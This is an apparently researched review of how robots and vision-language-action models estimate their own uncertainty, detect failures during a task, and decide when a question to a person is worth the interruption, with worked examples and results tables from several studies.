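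Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured how well different signals ranked the right objects above the wrong ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On the harder of two test sets, the answers of a vision-language model called Molmo scored 41.5 alone. Adding the second model raised the score to 57.2, while comparing Molmo's answers for five altered copies of each image instead raised it to 59.7. Using both gave 70.4, which suggests that the two signals detect different errors.

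The second model depends on labelled examples that resemble the robot's surroundings. Examples from a very different set of images helped little but did no harm. Kitchen photographs might show that an engine room is unfamiliar, but could not show which engine parts the robot tends to confuse. If nobody has labelled a defibrillator that the model took for a fire extinguisher, this method may miss the error too.

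### Looking again or asking a person

Once a robot doubts what it has seen, it can look again or ask. UQ-DAAAM only re-examines frames that it has already recorded, so it can't find a better one if the robot never passed the chimney at a useful angle. According to InternetUA, UQ-DAAAM's developers plan to have robots return to uncertain areas and take better pictures.

*Explore until Confident* (2024), by some of the researchers behind KnowNo, describes a robot that explores a building to answer a question and stops when it is confident enough of the answer. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone point out that this method measures confidence only in the final output. A wrong description in the robot's memory could therefore remain there until a later task relied on it.

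*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) directly compares looking with asking. Liu and Yang gave a robot arm a camera that it could move and a vision-language model that chose whether to look again, ask the person or select an object. They compared it with a robot that chose from its first view, and with two that could ask questions but could not move the camera before choosing. Each robot had one trial in each of nine scenes. The last two robots had the same results, so the table shows them together.

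| What the robot could do | Detail hidden or unreadable (5 scenes) | Person's preference unknown (2) | Object out of view (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from the first view | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, with a fixed camera | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Look again and ask | 5 | 2 | 2 |

In the first group of scenes, the robot with the moving camera found the missing detail without asking anything. The fixed-camera robots also succeeded, but each needed an answer from the person. But looking was sometimes slow. The moving-camera robot took 16 new views to find the first of two books with the same title, while the others asked one question.

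A robot could not learn which of three medicines the person wanted by looking more closely, but looking helped it ask a better question. One fixed-camera robot asked whether the person meant the object on the right with a colourful pattern. The robot that had looked more closely listed the medicines by name, and the person replied that they wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems. A robot that knew the boxes only by their colours could have done little with that answer.

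When the requested medicine was outside the first view, the fixed-camera robots offered the person a choice between the wrong boxes or picked one. In one of these scenes, the robot with the moving camera reported that it could not see the medicine, then kept searching after the person repeated the name. These results illustrate the difference between looking and asking, but with one trial per scene they can't show how often each approach succeeds. The fixed-camera robots also had no way to succeed when the object was out of view.

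The choice therefore depends first on where the missing information is. In the puzzle game, for example, the Worker could not have learned from another view which of several look-alike pieces the Helper meant. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes a robot that can also physically handle an object that it can't inspect well enough from where it stands.

Sometimes the robot could resolve its doubt by either looking or asking, as with the two books. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends asking when a targeted question would take less effort than more sensing. A person standing beside the defibrillator could identify it in a second, whereas the robot might have to cross the building to look.

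Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a planner that makes this trade-off. At each step, the robot can ask an open question, confirm one object, remove an obstacle or pick up a target. The planner chooses by weighing the likely information gain against the effort each action takes. They tested versions of the system in 70 trials with scattered and piled objects, using instructions such as "pick all medical objects". Versions that estimated their uncertainty succeeded significantly more often than versions in which GPT-5.1 chose the actions without such an estimate.

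Giving GPT-5.1 the same perception software did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong object too early, when it could have asked or cleared the view first.

Looking or asking does not settle a conflict between what the robot sees and what a person tells it. For example, a person may know that someone has refilled a bottle, while the camera can read only the old label. Liu and Yang did not test such cases, but they suggest that a robot would have to judge how reliable each source is before choosing whether to check again or wait.

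## Estimating whether the robot can complete the task

A robot that has understood a request and found the right medicine can still drop it on the way back. To warn the user of this risk, the robot needs to estimate its own ability to complete the task, which depends on its gripper, the object and the conditions in the room.

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that collects bins of screws for a person building gearboxes. Before lifting a full bin, the robot says, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person could then lift the bin, take out half the screws or ask for a reason.

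The robot in this example is fairly sure that it will fail. Norton and colleagues separate such a prediction of poor performance from uncertainty about the prediction. A robot that has dropped nine of its last ten full bins can predict another drop with some confidence, while a robot that has never lifted a bin can't predict much either way. Both might report "low confidence", but the first should hand over the job and the second could try it where a drop does no harm. Competence also depends on the standard. The same robot may be competent to deliver the bin in ten minutes but not in two.

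### Simulating the task in advance

A robot with a simulator of itself and its surroundings can attempt the task many times in simulation before starting the real one. Outcome assessment compares the results of these runs with the minimum that the user will accept. In the simplest version, the robot would report the share of runs that met this minimum, such as 80 out of 100. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested a version that also reflects how good or bad each run was.

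In one study, a simulated robot had to cross a grid to reach a goal. It lost one point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for driving into a crater, which ended the task. Patches of debris could push it off course. Before each task, the robot simulated 100 runs, and the software compared the total reward from runs that scored above zero with the total loss from runs that scored below zero.

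Suppose 80 of 100 runs reach the goal in 30 moves, for 70 points each, and the other 20 end in a crater after 10 moves, for −110 each. The good runs contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 and the bad ones 0.2 × 110 = 22, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. This is lower than the 4 to 1 odds of success because a failure loses more points than a success gains. The software then rescales the ratio and converts it into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

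The forecast is only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a patch of oil on the floor, none of the 100 runs will include it, and increasing the number to 1,000 wouldn't help. A correct forecast can also go out of date, for example when rubble falls across the route after the robot has set off.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, address the second problem by having the robot compare each observation with what the simulation predicted. They use a surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. Suppose the robot expected to be in one of four places, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. If it is in the first place, the index is 0.40. If it is in the third, the index is only 0.02, which signals a surprise. When the index falls below a chosen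 threshold, the robot reruns its simulations from where it is now and reports the new result.

This takes less computing than constant re-simulation, and the new forecast can be more favourable than the old one if the route is clearer than expected. But the index can only respond to a surprise once it appears in the robot's measurements, so it would not warn of a crater that the robot has yet to detect.

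### What people did with the forecasts

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) report in *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* that robots' forecasts of their own competence helped operators judge when to rely on the robots. Their earlier 2022 paper gives detailed results from an online study of this kind with 155 people.

Participants guided the simulated robot across the grid and could see only its immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Each task carried a bonus of five points. Participants lost all five if the robot drove into a crater, three if they aborted and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand. In some tasks the robot gave no forecast. In the others, it gave either the forecast from its simulations or a random label, depending on the participant's group. The robot's driving also varied between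 groups, and the worse version chose half its moves at random.

Teams failed significantly less often with real forecasts than with none. Participants also aborted more often when they had a forecast, so some of the avoided failures were abandoned tasks rather than successful trips. Avoiding failure this way is still useful if the robot is expensive and can't be retrieved. The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person completed about eight.

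Participants took over more of the driving when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, but Conlon and colleagues found that they tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. A robot that misjudges its own ability can therefore lead its partner to the wrong choice. Some of the real forecasts may also have been too optimistic because, according to the paper, the simulations used the good driving policy, apparently even for robots that then made half their moves at random.

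The forecasts slightly raised people's ratings of the robot's capability and reliability, but neither increase was statistically significant. Better driving raised both ratings a great deal. The later paper lists increased trust among its findings, but the earlier paper's published figures support the effect on behaviour much more strongly than an increase in trust.

### Scoring a robot's self-assessment

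If people act on a robot's forecasts, someone needs to check them against what the robot then does. Calibration and AUROC both apply, with task success as the outcome. Norton and colleagues collect several other measures that relate more closely to the decisions a team has to make.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how a robot's success rate changes as it turns down more of the tasks it doubts. Suppose a robot would succeed at 70 of 100 tasks. If it rejects the 20 it is least confident about, and 18 of those would have failed, it succeeds at 68 of the remaining 80, or 85%. If its confidence were unrelated to its chance of success, the rate would stay near 70% however many tasks it rejected. A related measure adds points for right decisions, subtracts points for wrong ones and assigns a separate score for declining, so a robot can't score well by refusing everything.

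One measure of a warning given during a task is its forecasting time, the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself. An accurate warning half a second before a glass hits the floor leaves a person almost no time to act.

Platt scaling, a common way to recalibrate a robot's scores, fits an S-shaped curve that converts them into success rates. Like temperature scaling, it does little to improve discrimination between success and failure. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich instead trained a second model to assess the robot's self-assessments, using four features. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, this model calibrated the scores as well as Platt scaling did. It also discriminated very well between success and failure, even where the original scores were much worse at it.

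### Reading confidence from a VLA's action tokens

A faithful simulator of a cluttered kitchen is hard to build and slow to run. Confidence is easier and faster to estimate with a token-based VLA, which assigns a probability to every token in its next movement. OpenVLA uses seven tokens to control the gripper's position, rotation and opening. If the chosen tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.70, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.99, their average of 0.86 can serve as the robot's confidence that it will finish the task.

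Zollo and Zemel tested this average on OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, using household tasks in the LIBERO simulator. They also tested compressed versions of OpenVLA, for a total of 22 combinations of model and task set with 500 trials each. In the main tests, they read the confidence before the robot's first movement, when a warning is most useful. The table shows four of the combinations. The last column is the Brier score a robot would get by stating the average success rate every time.

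| Model and task set | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, varied objects | 88.0% | 0.06 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.38 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, varied objects | 93.6% | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| UniVLA, varied positions | 97.2% | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

OpenVLA's calibration was good on tasks it usually completed and very poor on long tasks. Its error of 0.38 and success rate of 53% on the long tasks fit an average confidence of about 91%, which would make it overconfident. UniVLA must have been mostly underconfident, because it failed so rarely that overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its error. Zollo and Zemel suggest that UniVLA's tokens are a worse guide to success because they are compressed codes that a decoder later turns into movements, whereas OpenVLA's represent movements directly.

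The last two columns are less encouraging than the calibration errors, because in all 22 combinations a constant equal to the success rate would have had a better Brier score than the model's confidence. Nobody knows the success rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that confidence before the first movement contains little information about individual trials. In a similar check, Zollo and Zemel replaced each model's confidence with its average, and the Brier scores generally changed little.

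### Correcting the token scores

A VLA's confidence can change when someone rephrases the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and averaged the VLA's confidence over them. The robot still acted on the original wording. This prompt ensemble reduced OpenVLA's calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on tasks with varied positions, from 0.060 to 0.036 with varied objects and from 0.151 to 0.116 with varied goals. The other models improved little, and MolmoAct's error rose very slightly.

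Brier scores improved much less, from 0.150 to 0.145 in the first of those cases. The average may also not describe confidence in the movement the robot makes. Leaving aside the gripper's opening, OpenVLA's first movement under a new wording exactly matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, so most of the confidence scores in the average belong to slightly different movements.

Their other correction fits a separate Platt curve for each dimension of movement and then averages the results:

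confidence = (1/D) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d)

Here p_d is the probability of the chosen token in dimension d, D is the number of dimensions, and σ is the S-shaped curve, with a slope and offset fitted to each dimension. The curves are fitted separately because nearly every training example includes opening or closing the gripper, whereas large wrist rotations may be rare, so the same probability can mean different things in different dimensions. Calibration error varied by up to a factor of two between dimensions. Separate curves fitted on a fifth of the trials reduced the overall error by up to almost 20% compared with a single curve.

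Waiting until the robot is partway through a task can help more than either correction. OpenVLA's calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, when its confidence also differed most between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. In one run, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before it touched the bottle, and it went on to knock the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when its confidence was unusually low for that stage would have prevented the accident, but it would also have interrupted another run in which the robot gripped the bottle and succeeded.

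### Why flow models need a different signal

Many newer VLAs don't produce tokens for their movements. A flow-matching model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, each time following a predicted velocity, until they form a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. There is no list of options with a probability for each, so the method above has nothing to average. (Diffusion models also turn noise into movements step by step and raise the same difficulty.)

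One could start from several sets of random numbers and see how much the resulting movements differ. But a robot that can grasp a mug equally well from the left or the right will produce very different movements without being in any difficulty. *LM-X* (2026) makes this point and trains the model to predict the size of its own error along with each velocity. The training loss for each velocity is

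½ e^(−ρ) (v − u)² + ½ ρ

where v is the predicted velocity, u the correct one and ρ the logarithm of the expected squared error. Reporting too small an error makes the first term large, and reporting too big an error makes the second term large. The paper notes that this does not isolate a lack of knowledge or certify that the robot is safe in unfamiliar situations.

An ensemble of trained models is a more direct way to detect a lack of knowledge, but training one at this scale takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model on the same data in different orders. They compare the velocities the two copies predict at the same point. If both copies have learned that a mug has two good grasps, they should predict similar velocities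 from any given starting point, even though different starting points lead to different grasps. If neither has learned what to do, their predictions are likely to diverge.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the difference between the two models' distributions of movements is

D = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities and s runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished movement. A disagreement at s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as an equal one at s = 0.5, because the model has less opportunity left to correct it. With three different robot models, this score predicted which tasks the robot would find hard better than six alternatives did, including the spread of sampled movements. A task can still look easy and be hard to carry out. Römer and colleagues give complex contact between objects as an example, which would cover a wrench lying flat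 against a steel plate.

### Detecting failure during the task

A forecast made from the first camera image can't account for a grip that slips during the task, so a runtime detector monitors the VLA's current attempt and raises an alarm when it seems likely to fail.

One kind of detector examines the VLA's internal features, the numbers that its network computes on the way to a movement. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a small network on features from successful and failed runs. The network then gives a failure score for each planned movement before the robot makes it. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for examples of failure by measuring how far the current features are from those in the VLA's training data:

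d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The distance measures how far the features f are from their average μ, taking into account how they normally vary together, which the matrix Σ describes. An unusual combination of features therefore gives a large distance even if each number alone looks ordinary.

A detector can also look for plans that keep changing. The VLA π0 plans 50 movements, carries out five and plans again, so most of the old plan overlaps with the new one. Seligmann and colleagues measure the disagreement in the overlap and divide it by the range of the planned motion, so a small disagreement counts more when the robot is doing delicate work. If the old and new plans put the gripper 2 cm apart, the score is 0.5 when the planned motion spans 4 cm and 0.05 when it spans 40 cm.

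The remaining approach is to alter the model slightly and see whether its plan changes. Römer and colleagues added small random noise to the VLA's parameters and compared the altered copy with the original, which removes the need to train a second model. On a real robot, with new objects such as fruit in the background, the two-model detector that needed the least computation had a balanced accuracy of 70%, and the version with added noise had 68%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing gives 50%. A detector with four trained copies reached 78%, but each planning step took about two and a half times as long.

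### How well the detectors work on new tasks

A useful detector has to work on tasks where nobody has collected failures. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained detectors on three long household tasks in simulation and tested them on seven others. Their own detector, FailureSpot, first learns from unusual patterns in the robot's movements. People then mark when things went wrong in the 15% of runs the detector is least certain about. The table gives AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones on the seven new tasks. Ma, Liu and Zhu ran all the detectors themselves, and the table uses the better of two versions each for SAFE and FailureSpot.

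| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 0.64 | 0.73 | – |
| FailureSpot | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

FailureSpot was clearly better for two of the VLAs, but no detector in the study did much better than chance at identifying OpenVLA's failed runs. OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so there is no overlap to compare. It also tends to fail by coming to a standstill.

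How a VLA fails seems to affect failure detection as much as the quality of the detector does. Ma and colleagues trained a detector only on movement patterns. On the new tasks, its AUROC was 0.74 for π0-FAST but 0.30 for π0, which is worse than guessing because the detector usually rated a failed run as safer than a successful one. π0-FAST often fails by swinging its arm about, which produces large and inconsistent movements. π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, and its plans stay consistent.

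Seligmann and colleagues similarly found that measuring disagreement between plans caught jerky, erratic motion, while checking for unfamiliar features was better at catching endless retries. They also measured how early each alarm came, using simulated tasks with changes such as new camera angles. In the next table, detection is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Time is roughly the fraction of a failed run that passes before the alarm, averaged over possible thresholds, with a missed failure scored as 1.

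| Signal | X-VLA: detection | X-VLA: time | π0.5: detection | π0.5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar features | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Disagreement between plans | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Either of these | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Disagreement among 32 sampled plans | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The most accurate signal for X-VLA was the least accurate for π0.5, and it was the slowest for both. A team would therefore have to test detectors on the VLA it intends to use. The combined detector was never far behind the best in this table and added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. In tests on six real tasks, it was nearly always among the three best methods.

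Unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason for a robot to stop. A new pan on the counter may be unlike anything in the training data and make no difference to the task. In tests by Römer and colleagues, two detectors that looked only for unusual observations raised no alarm in 58% and 54% of successful runs, compared with 81% for a detector based on disagreement between two models.

All of these detectors can miss a robot that does the wrong thing smoothly. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. If a robot misreads "the small wrench" and picks up the large one, its features may look normal and its plans may agree, because it is carrying out the wrong task competently.

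### Why an alarm can come too late

SAFE's training data has one label for each run, so if a robot's grip slips at step 70 of a 100-step run, the 69 normal steps before the slip are labelled as failures too. Similar steps from successful runs are labelled as normal. Ma and colleagues argue that these contradictory examples make it harder for the detector to distinguish normal steps from failures. The detector may then raise an alarm while the robot is still doing well, or its score may rise so gradually after the slip that it crosses the threshold too late.

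Smoothing causes another delay. A robot sometimes changes its plan for good reasons, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score to respond only to persistent disagreement. Each new score is 90% of the old smoothed score plus 10% of the latest disagreement. If disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to pass 0.5. Less smoothing would give faster alarms but more false ones. The threshold involves the same trade-off, and developers usually set it with conformal prediction on successful runs to limit false alarms.

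Some signals also stop being informative after the robot has failed. A VLA that has knocked over the wine bottle may have high confidence in its next movement even though it can no longer complete the task. Zollo and Zemel found that the confidence of failed and successful runs moved closer together again near the end. Camera-based detectors have a more basic limitation, because they can detect a mistake only once it is visible.

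The reported detection times don't all measure the same thing. An alarm 20% of the way through a run is late if the robot broke a glass at 10%. VLA-FAIL's measure doesn't use the moment of failure, which its developers consider arbitrary when a robot can retry. Ma, Liu and Zhu did mark that moment, frame by frame, and at FailureSpot's most accurate setting the average alarm came before the average start of failure. Individual alarms could still have come late, and the paper did not test whether someone could step in and save the task, which it leaves to future work.

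### A robot that stops and waits

*"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026) describes a robot, announced by the Technical University of Munich in November 2026, that uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model and continually assesses whether it can do what someone has asked. When it is unsure, it stops and waits for help. A researcher then guides it through the unfamiliar movement, and the recording becomes training data. Ralf Römer, who led the work with Angela Schoellig, says that concentrating on uncertain situations reduces the amount of training by up to 20%.

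The software probably detects uncertainty by comparing velocities as described above, since Römer and Schoellig also co-wrote that paper and it uses the same score for both purposes. To choose what to teach next, the software scores many possible starting scenes for each task. It is more likely to choose tasks with high average uncertainty, and then selects the most uncertain scene in the chosen task for a demonstration. Choosing tasks partly at random stops it from using every demonstration on one difficult case.

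Römer and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls, and place a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. After 150 demonstrations, average success was 47% with their method, compared with 39% for the best alternative method of choosing demonstrations. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match this method's results, if they matched them at all. These averages include credit for partly completed tasks, so even with the best method the robot left much of the work undone.

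New training can also make a robot worse at what it could already do. The press release describes giving each new skill its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that the system switches on when needed. The paper instead addresses the problem by mixing old training examples with the new ones, so the adapters presumably come from other work by the group.

Across simulated and real tests, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 72% and raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. At roughly these rates, a robot that stopped at every alarm would interrupt about one in five runs that would have succeeded and continue through more than a third of those that would fail. Schoellig says that people who work with such robots every day develop greater confidence in them. Some of that confidence could be misplaced, particularly if people come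 to assume that a robot can finish the job because it hasn't stopped.

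## Deciding whether a question is worth the interruption

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question from a robot. A question takes up the person's time and may interrupt other work, and some mistakes are less trouble than the question that would prevent them. If the two wrenches on the bench are identical, the robot can't tell which one the speaker means, but either will do. A prediction set containing both would still trigger a question, because it shows only which options the robot can't rule out, not how bad a mistake would be.

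A better rule compares two expected costs. The robot should ask when

(1 − p) · W > Q + r · W

where p is the probability that its interpretation is right, W is the cost of acting on a wrong one, Q is the cost of the question, and r is the probability that the robot still acts wrongly after hearing the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces this kind of reasoning to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the value of information. People may follow a similar rule themselves. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do if they knew everything relevant.

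Suppose fetching the wrong wrench wastes 60 seconds and asking a question takes 10. The table shows the expected time lost with each choice, in seconds.

| Robot's chance of being right | Act at once | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| 75% | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 90% | 6 | 10 | 22 |

With reliable answers, the robot should ask when it is 60% confident and act when it is 90% confident, and the break-even point is 83%. If the answer is wrong 20% of the time, asking takes an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds, including the time lost to wrong answers. Asking at 60% confidence then saves only two seconds on average, and the break-even point drops to 63%.

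A question is also worthless, even if it wouldn't bother anyone, when no answer could change what the robot does. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the person wants the small wrench rather than the large one, and the answers it hears are right 80% of the time. If it hears "the large one", the probability that the person wants the small wrench is still 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%. The robot should therefore fetch the small wrench whichever answer it hears.

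### Setting the price of a mistake

*CATWAY* scores mistakes in points rather than seconds: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for acting on an ambiguous one, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when the chance that it is clear exceeds 83%. If it is either clear or unsafe, the cutoff rises to 95%. An operator can change the points and get new cutoffs without refitting the robot's probability estimates. However, somebody has to choose the points, and the paper describes them as a statement of preference.

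Some methods apply a fixed penalty to every question. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing the share of steps on which it helped correctly by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks questions and is right half the time scores 0.50, while one that asks a question at every step and is right 95% of the time scores 0.475. This scoring may be reasonable for a robot that hands over spoons, but it would be a poor way to judge one that hands over medicines.

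*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that compares the burden of interrupting with its entropy over the person's possible goals. Entropy doesn't reflect the stakes either, since it is the same whether the robot is choosing between two equally likely wrenches or two equally likely medicines. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that follows the rule above more closely. It calculates the value of acting on its most likely interpretation and the value of asking its best yes-or-no question, and asks only if the question is worth more.

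### A robot that asked "this one?"

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes an early robot from Brown University that weighed these costs. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, used a person's words and the direction of their pointing arm to update the probability that each object on the table was the one they wanted. It could pick an object, wait for more evidence, or hold its gripper over its best guess and ask, "this one?"

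Whitney and colleagues gave their robot 10 points for a correct pick, −12.5 for a wrong one, −6 for asking a question and −1 for waiting a moment. They based these scores on how many seconds each action took, then tuned them in simulations and a pilot study. If the robot has probability p of picking correctly, picking immediately earns an average of 10p − 12.5(1 − p) points. Asking a question that removes all doubt and then picking correctly earns 4. Ignoring waiting and misheard answers, the robot should therefore ask when its confidence is below about 73%. In practice, it planned two actions ahead by sampling what the person might say or do next.

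One answer could settle the choice between two objects. If the person asked for a marker and said "no" to the first of two, the robot inferred that they wanted the other and handed it over without asking again.

Sixteen people each made 54 requests to a robot for one of six objects (two bowls, two markers and two spoons). In a third of the trials the robot never asked a question, in another third it always asked at least one, and in the rest it asked selectively. For half the participants, identical objects lay side by side and far from the person, so pointing didn't reliably show which one the person wanted. In this layout, selective asking was about 11% more accurate than never asking and about a second faster than always asking. When the objects were well separated, all three versions were over 97% accurate, and selective asking saved 3.3 seconds over always asking.

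Always asking was slightly less accurate on average than selective asking, because each answer was another chance for the speech recogniser to fail. For example, it repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". These errors should count towards r, even though the person answered correctly. Never asking also caused delays, because an unsure robot could only wait, and the person often did not realise that it needed more information.

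Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) reports that asking selectively was significantly faster and more accurate than either always asking or never asking. The paper supports a narrower claim, that selective asking was about as fast as never asking and at least about as accurate as always asking. After the experiment, six of the 16 participants also wrongly believed that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of".

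### How false confidence defeats the rule

The rule works only if p is accurate. If a robot is 97% confident, it calculates an expected delay of 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 seconds from acting, so it never asks a 10-second question. If it is right only 60% of the time, acting wastes an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds, 14 more than asking would take. GPT-4.1's overconfident action probabilities in the puzzle game would have had the same effect.

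*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulated a robot arm that had failed at a task and had to choose a repair, either by diagnosing the failure itself or by asking a person. The simulation penalised the robot 1 point for a right repair, 11 for a wrong one and 3 for asking a question. The person's scripted answer named the true cause 80% of the time, was unhelpful 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right.

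Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a vision-language model designed for physical reasoning, correctly diagnosed about 31% of failed grasps from camera images when it had to choose a cause. At that accuracy, acting loses 7.9 points on average and asking loses 5.5. But when the model could also answer that the cause was impossible to determine, it reported 100% confidence for every failed grasp, even when it gave that answer. At 100% confidence, acting appears to lose 1 point and asking 4.5. The model asked in only 11% of cases when the prompt told it to apply the rule to its own estimate, but in 89% when the prompt gave the point losses and left the conclusion to the model.

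The penalty for asking a question also had little effect on how often the six models in the study asked. Raising it from 1 to 6 points should lower the break-even point from 82% to 24%, and at 10 points the robot should never ask. Three models asked every time, whatever the penalty. Another, Llama-3.2-11B, asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low.

Pathak and Krishna recommend staging failures before deployment, measuring how often the model diagnoses each type correctly, and using that figure for p. This removes the false confidence, but the robot then makes the same decision for every failure of a given type. The robot may also be able to get the answer without asking a person. In the same simulation, a simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the robot's force and gripper data. Four of the six models also diagnosed failures better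 when they received a short text summary of those data.

The value of an answer depends on whether the model can interpret it. The scripted person normally used the same terms as the model's list of causes. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the answers as a bystander might put them, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy after receiving an answer fell from 79% to 54%, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B's barely changed. An estimate of r based on answers that match the list's wording may therefore be too low for ordinary conversation.

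These were fairly small open models, and newer ones may respond better to stated costs. *CATWAY* tests Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. Including the table of costs in the prompt reduced the average loss on household instructions from 0.83 to 0.57 points, and calculating the decision outside the model from calibrated probabilities reduced it to 0.28. In a factory cell and on a delivery robot, which the developer had not used for calibration, the loss was 0.31 without the table, 0.17 with it and 0.05 with the outside calculation.

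The improvement required 432 labelled instructions and eleven model calls per decision instead of one. It also made the robot more hesitant. The robot carried out 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for the model with a plain prompt. Outside the household setting, the advantage over stating the costs in the prompt was statistically significant for only two of the six model versions.

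### Learning from past interventions

A robot can also learn when to ask for help from the outcomes of earlier requests, without relying on a model's stated confidence. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot that explores unfamiliar terrain under remote supervision. When the robot gets stuck or keeps covering the same ground, its supervisor can place a waypoint on the map to guide it out.

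At each step, the robot either continues or sends an alert. Its network receives recent measurements, including the robot's speed, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. The network estimates the long-term value of each choice, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimate. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human intervention would help. Learning these predictions improves the network's value estimates, though the predictions don't trigger alerts directly.

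The training data came from 134 simulated exploration runs with human interventions, which Jiang and colleagues expanded with a model of how novices and experts place waypoints. The robot gains a point for each step on which it explores new ground and loses one otherwise. If an alert leads to an intervention and measurable progress follows, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the newly explored area. This gives between 6 and 11 points, while an intervention without progress costs a point. If nobody responds, the robot loses a point if it makes progress anyway and gains one if it stays stuck.

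Unlike the cost-benefit rule, this reward includes no penalty for taking the supervisor's time when an intervention works. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid useless alerts, but not to weigh a small gain in explored area against the work that an alert interrupts.

In simulation, the robot explored more ground with the learned policy than with three alternatives. One alternative used fixed thresholds, sending an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. With simulated novices, the robot explored 217 square metres on average under the learned policy and 190 under the fixed thresholds. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 moments with and without human help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions were useful on average.

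Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels. The table gives averages per session.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
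|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Successful alerts | – | 47% | 63% |
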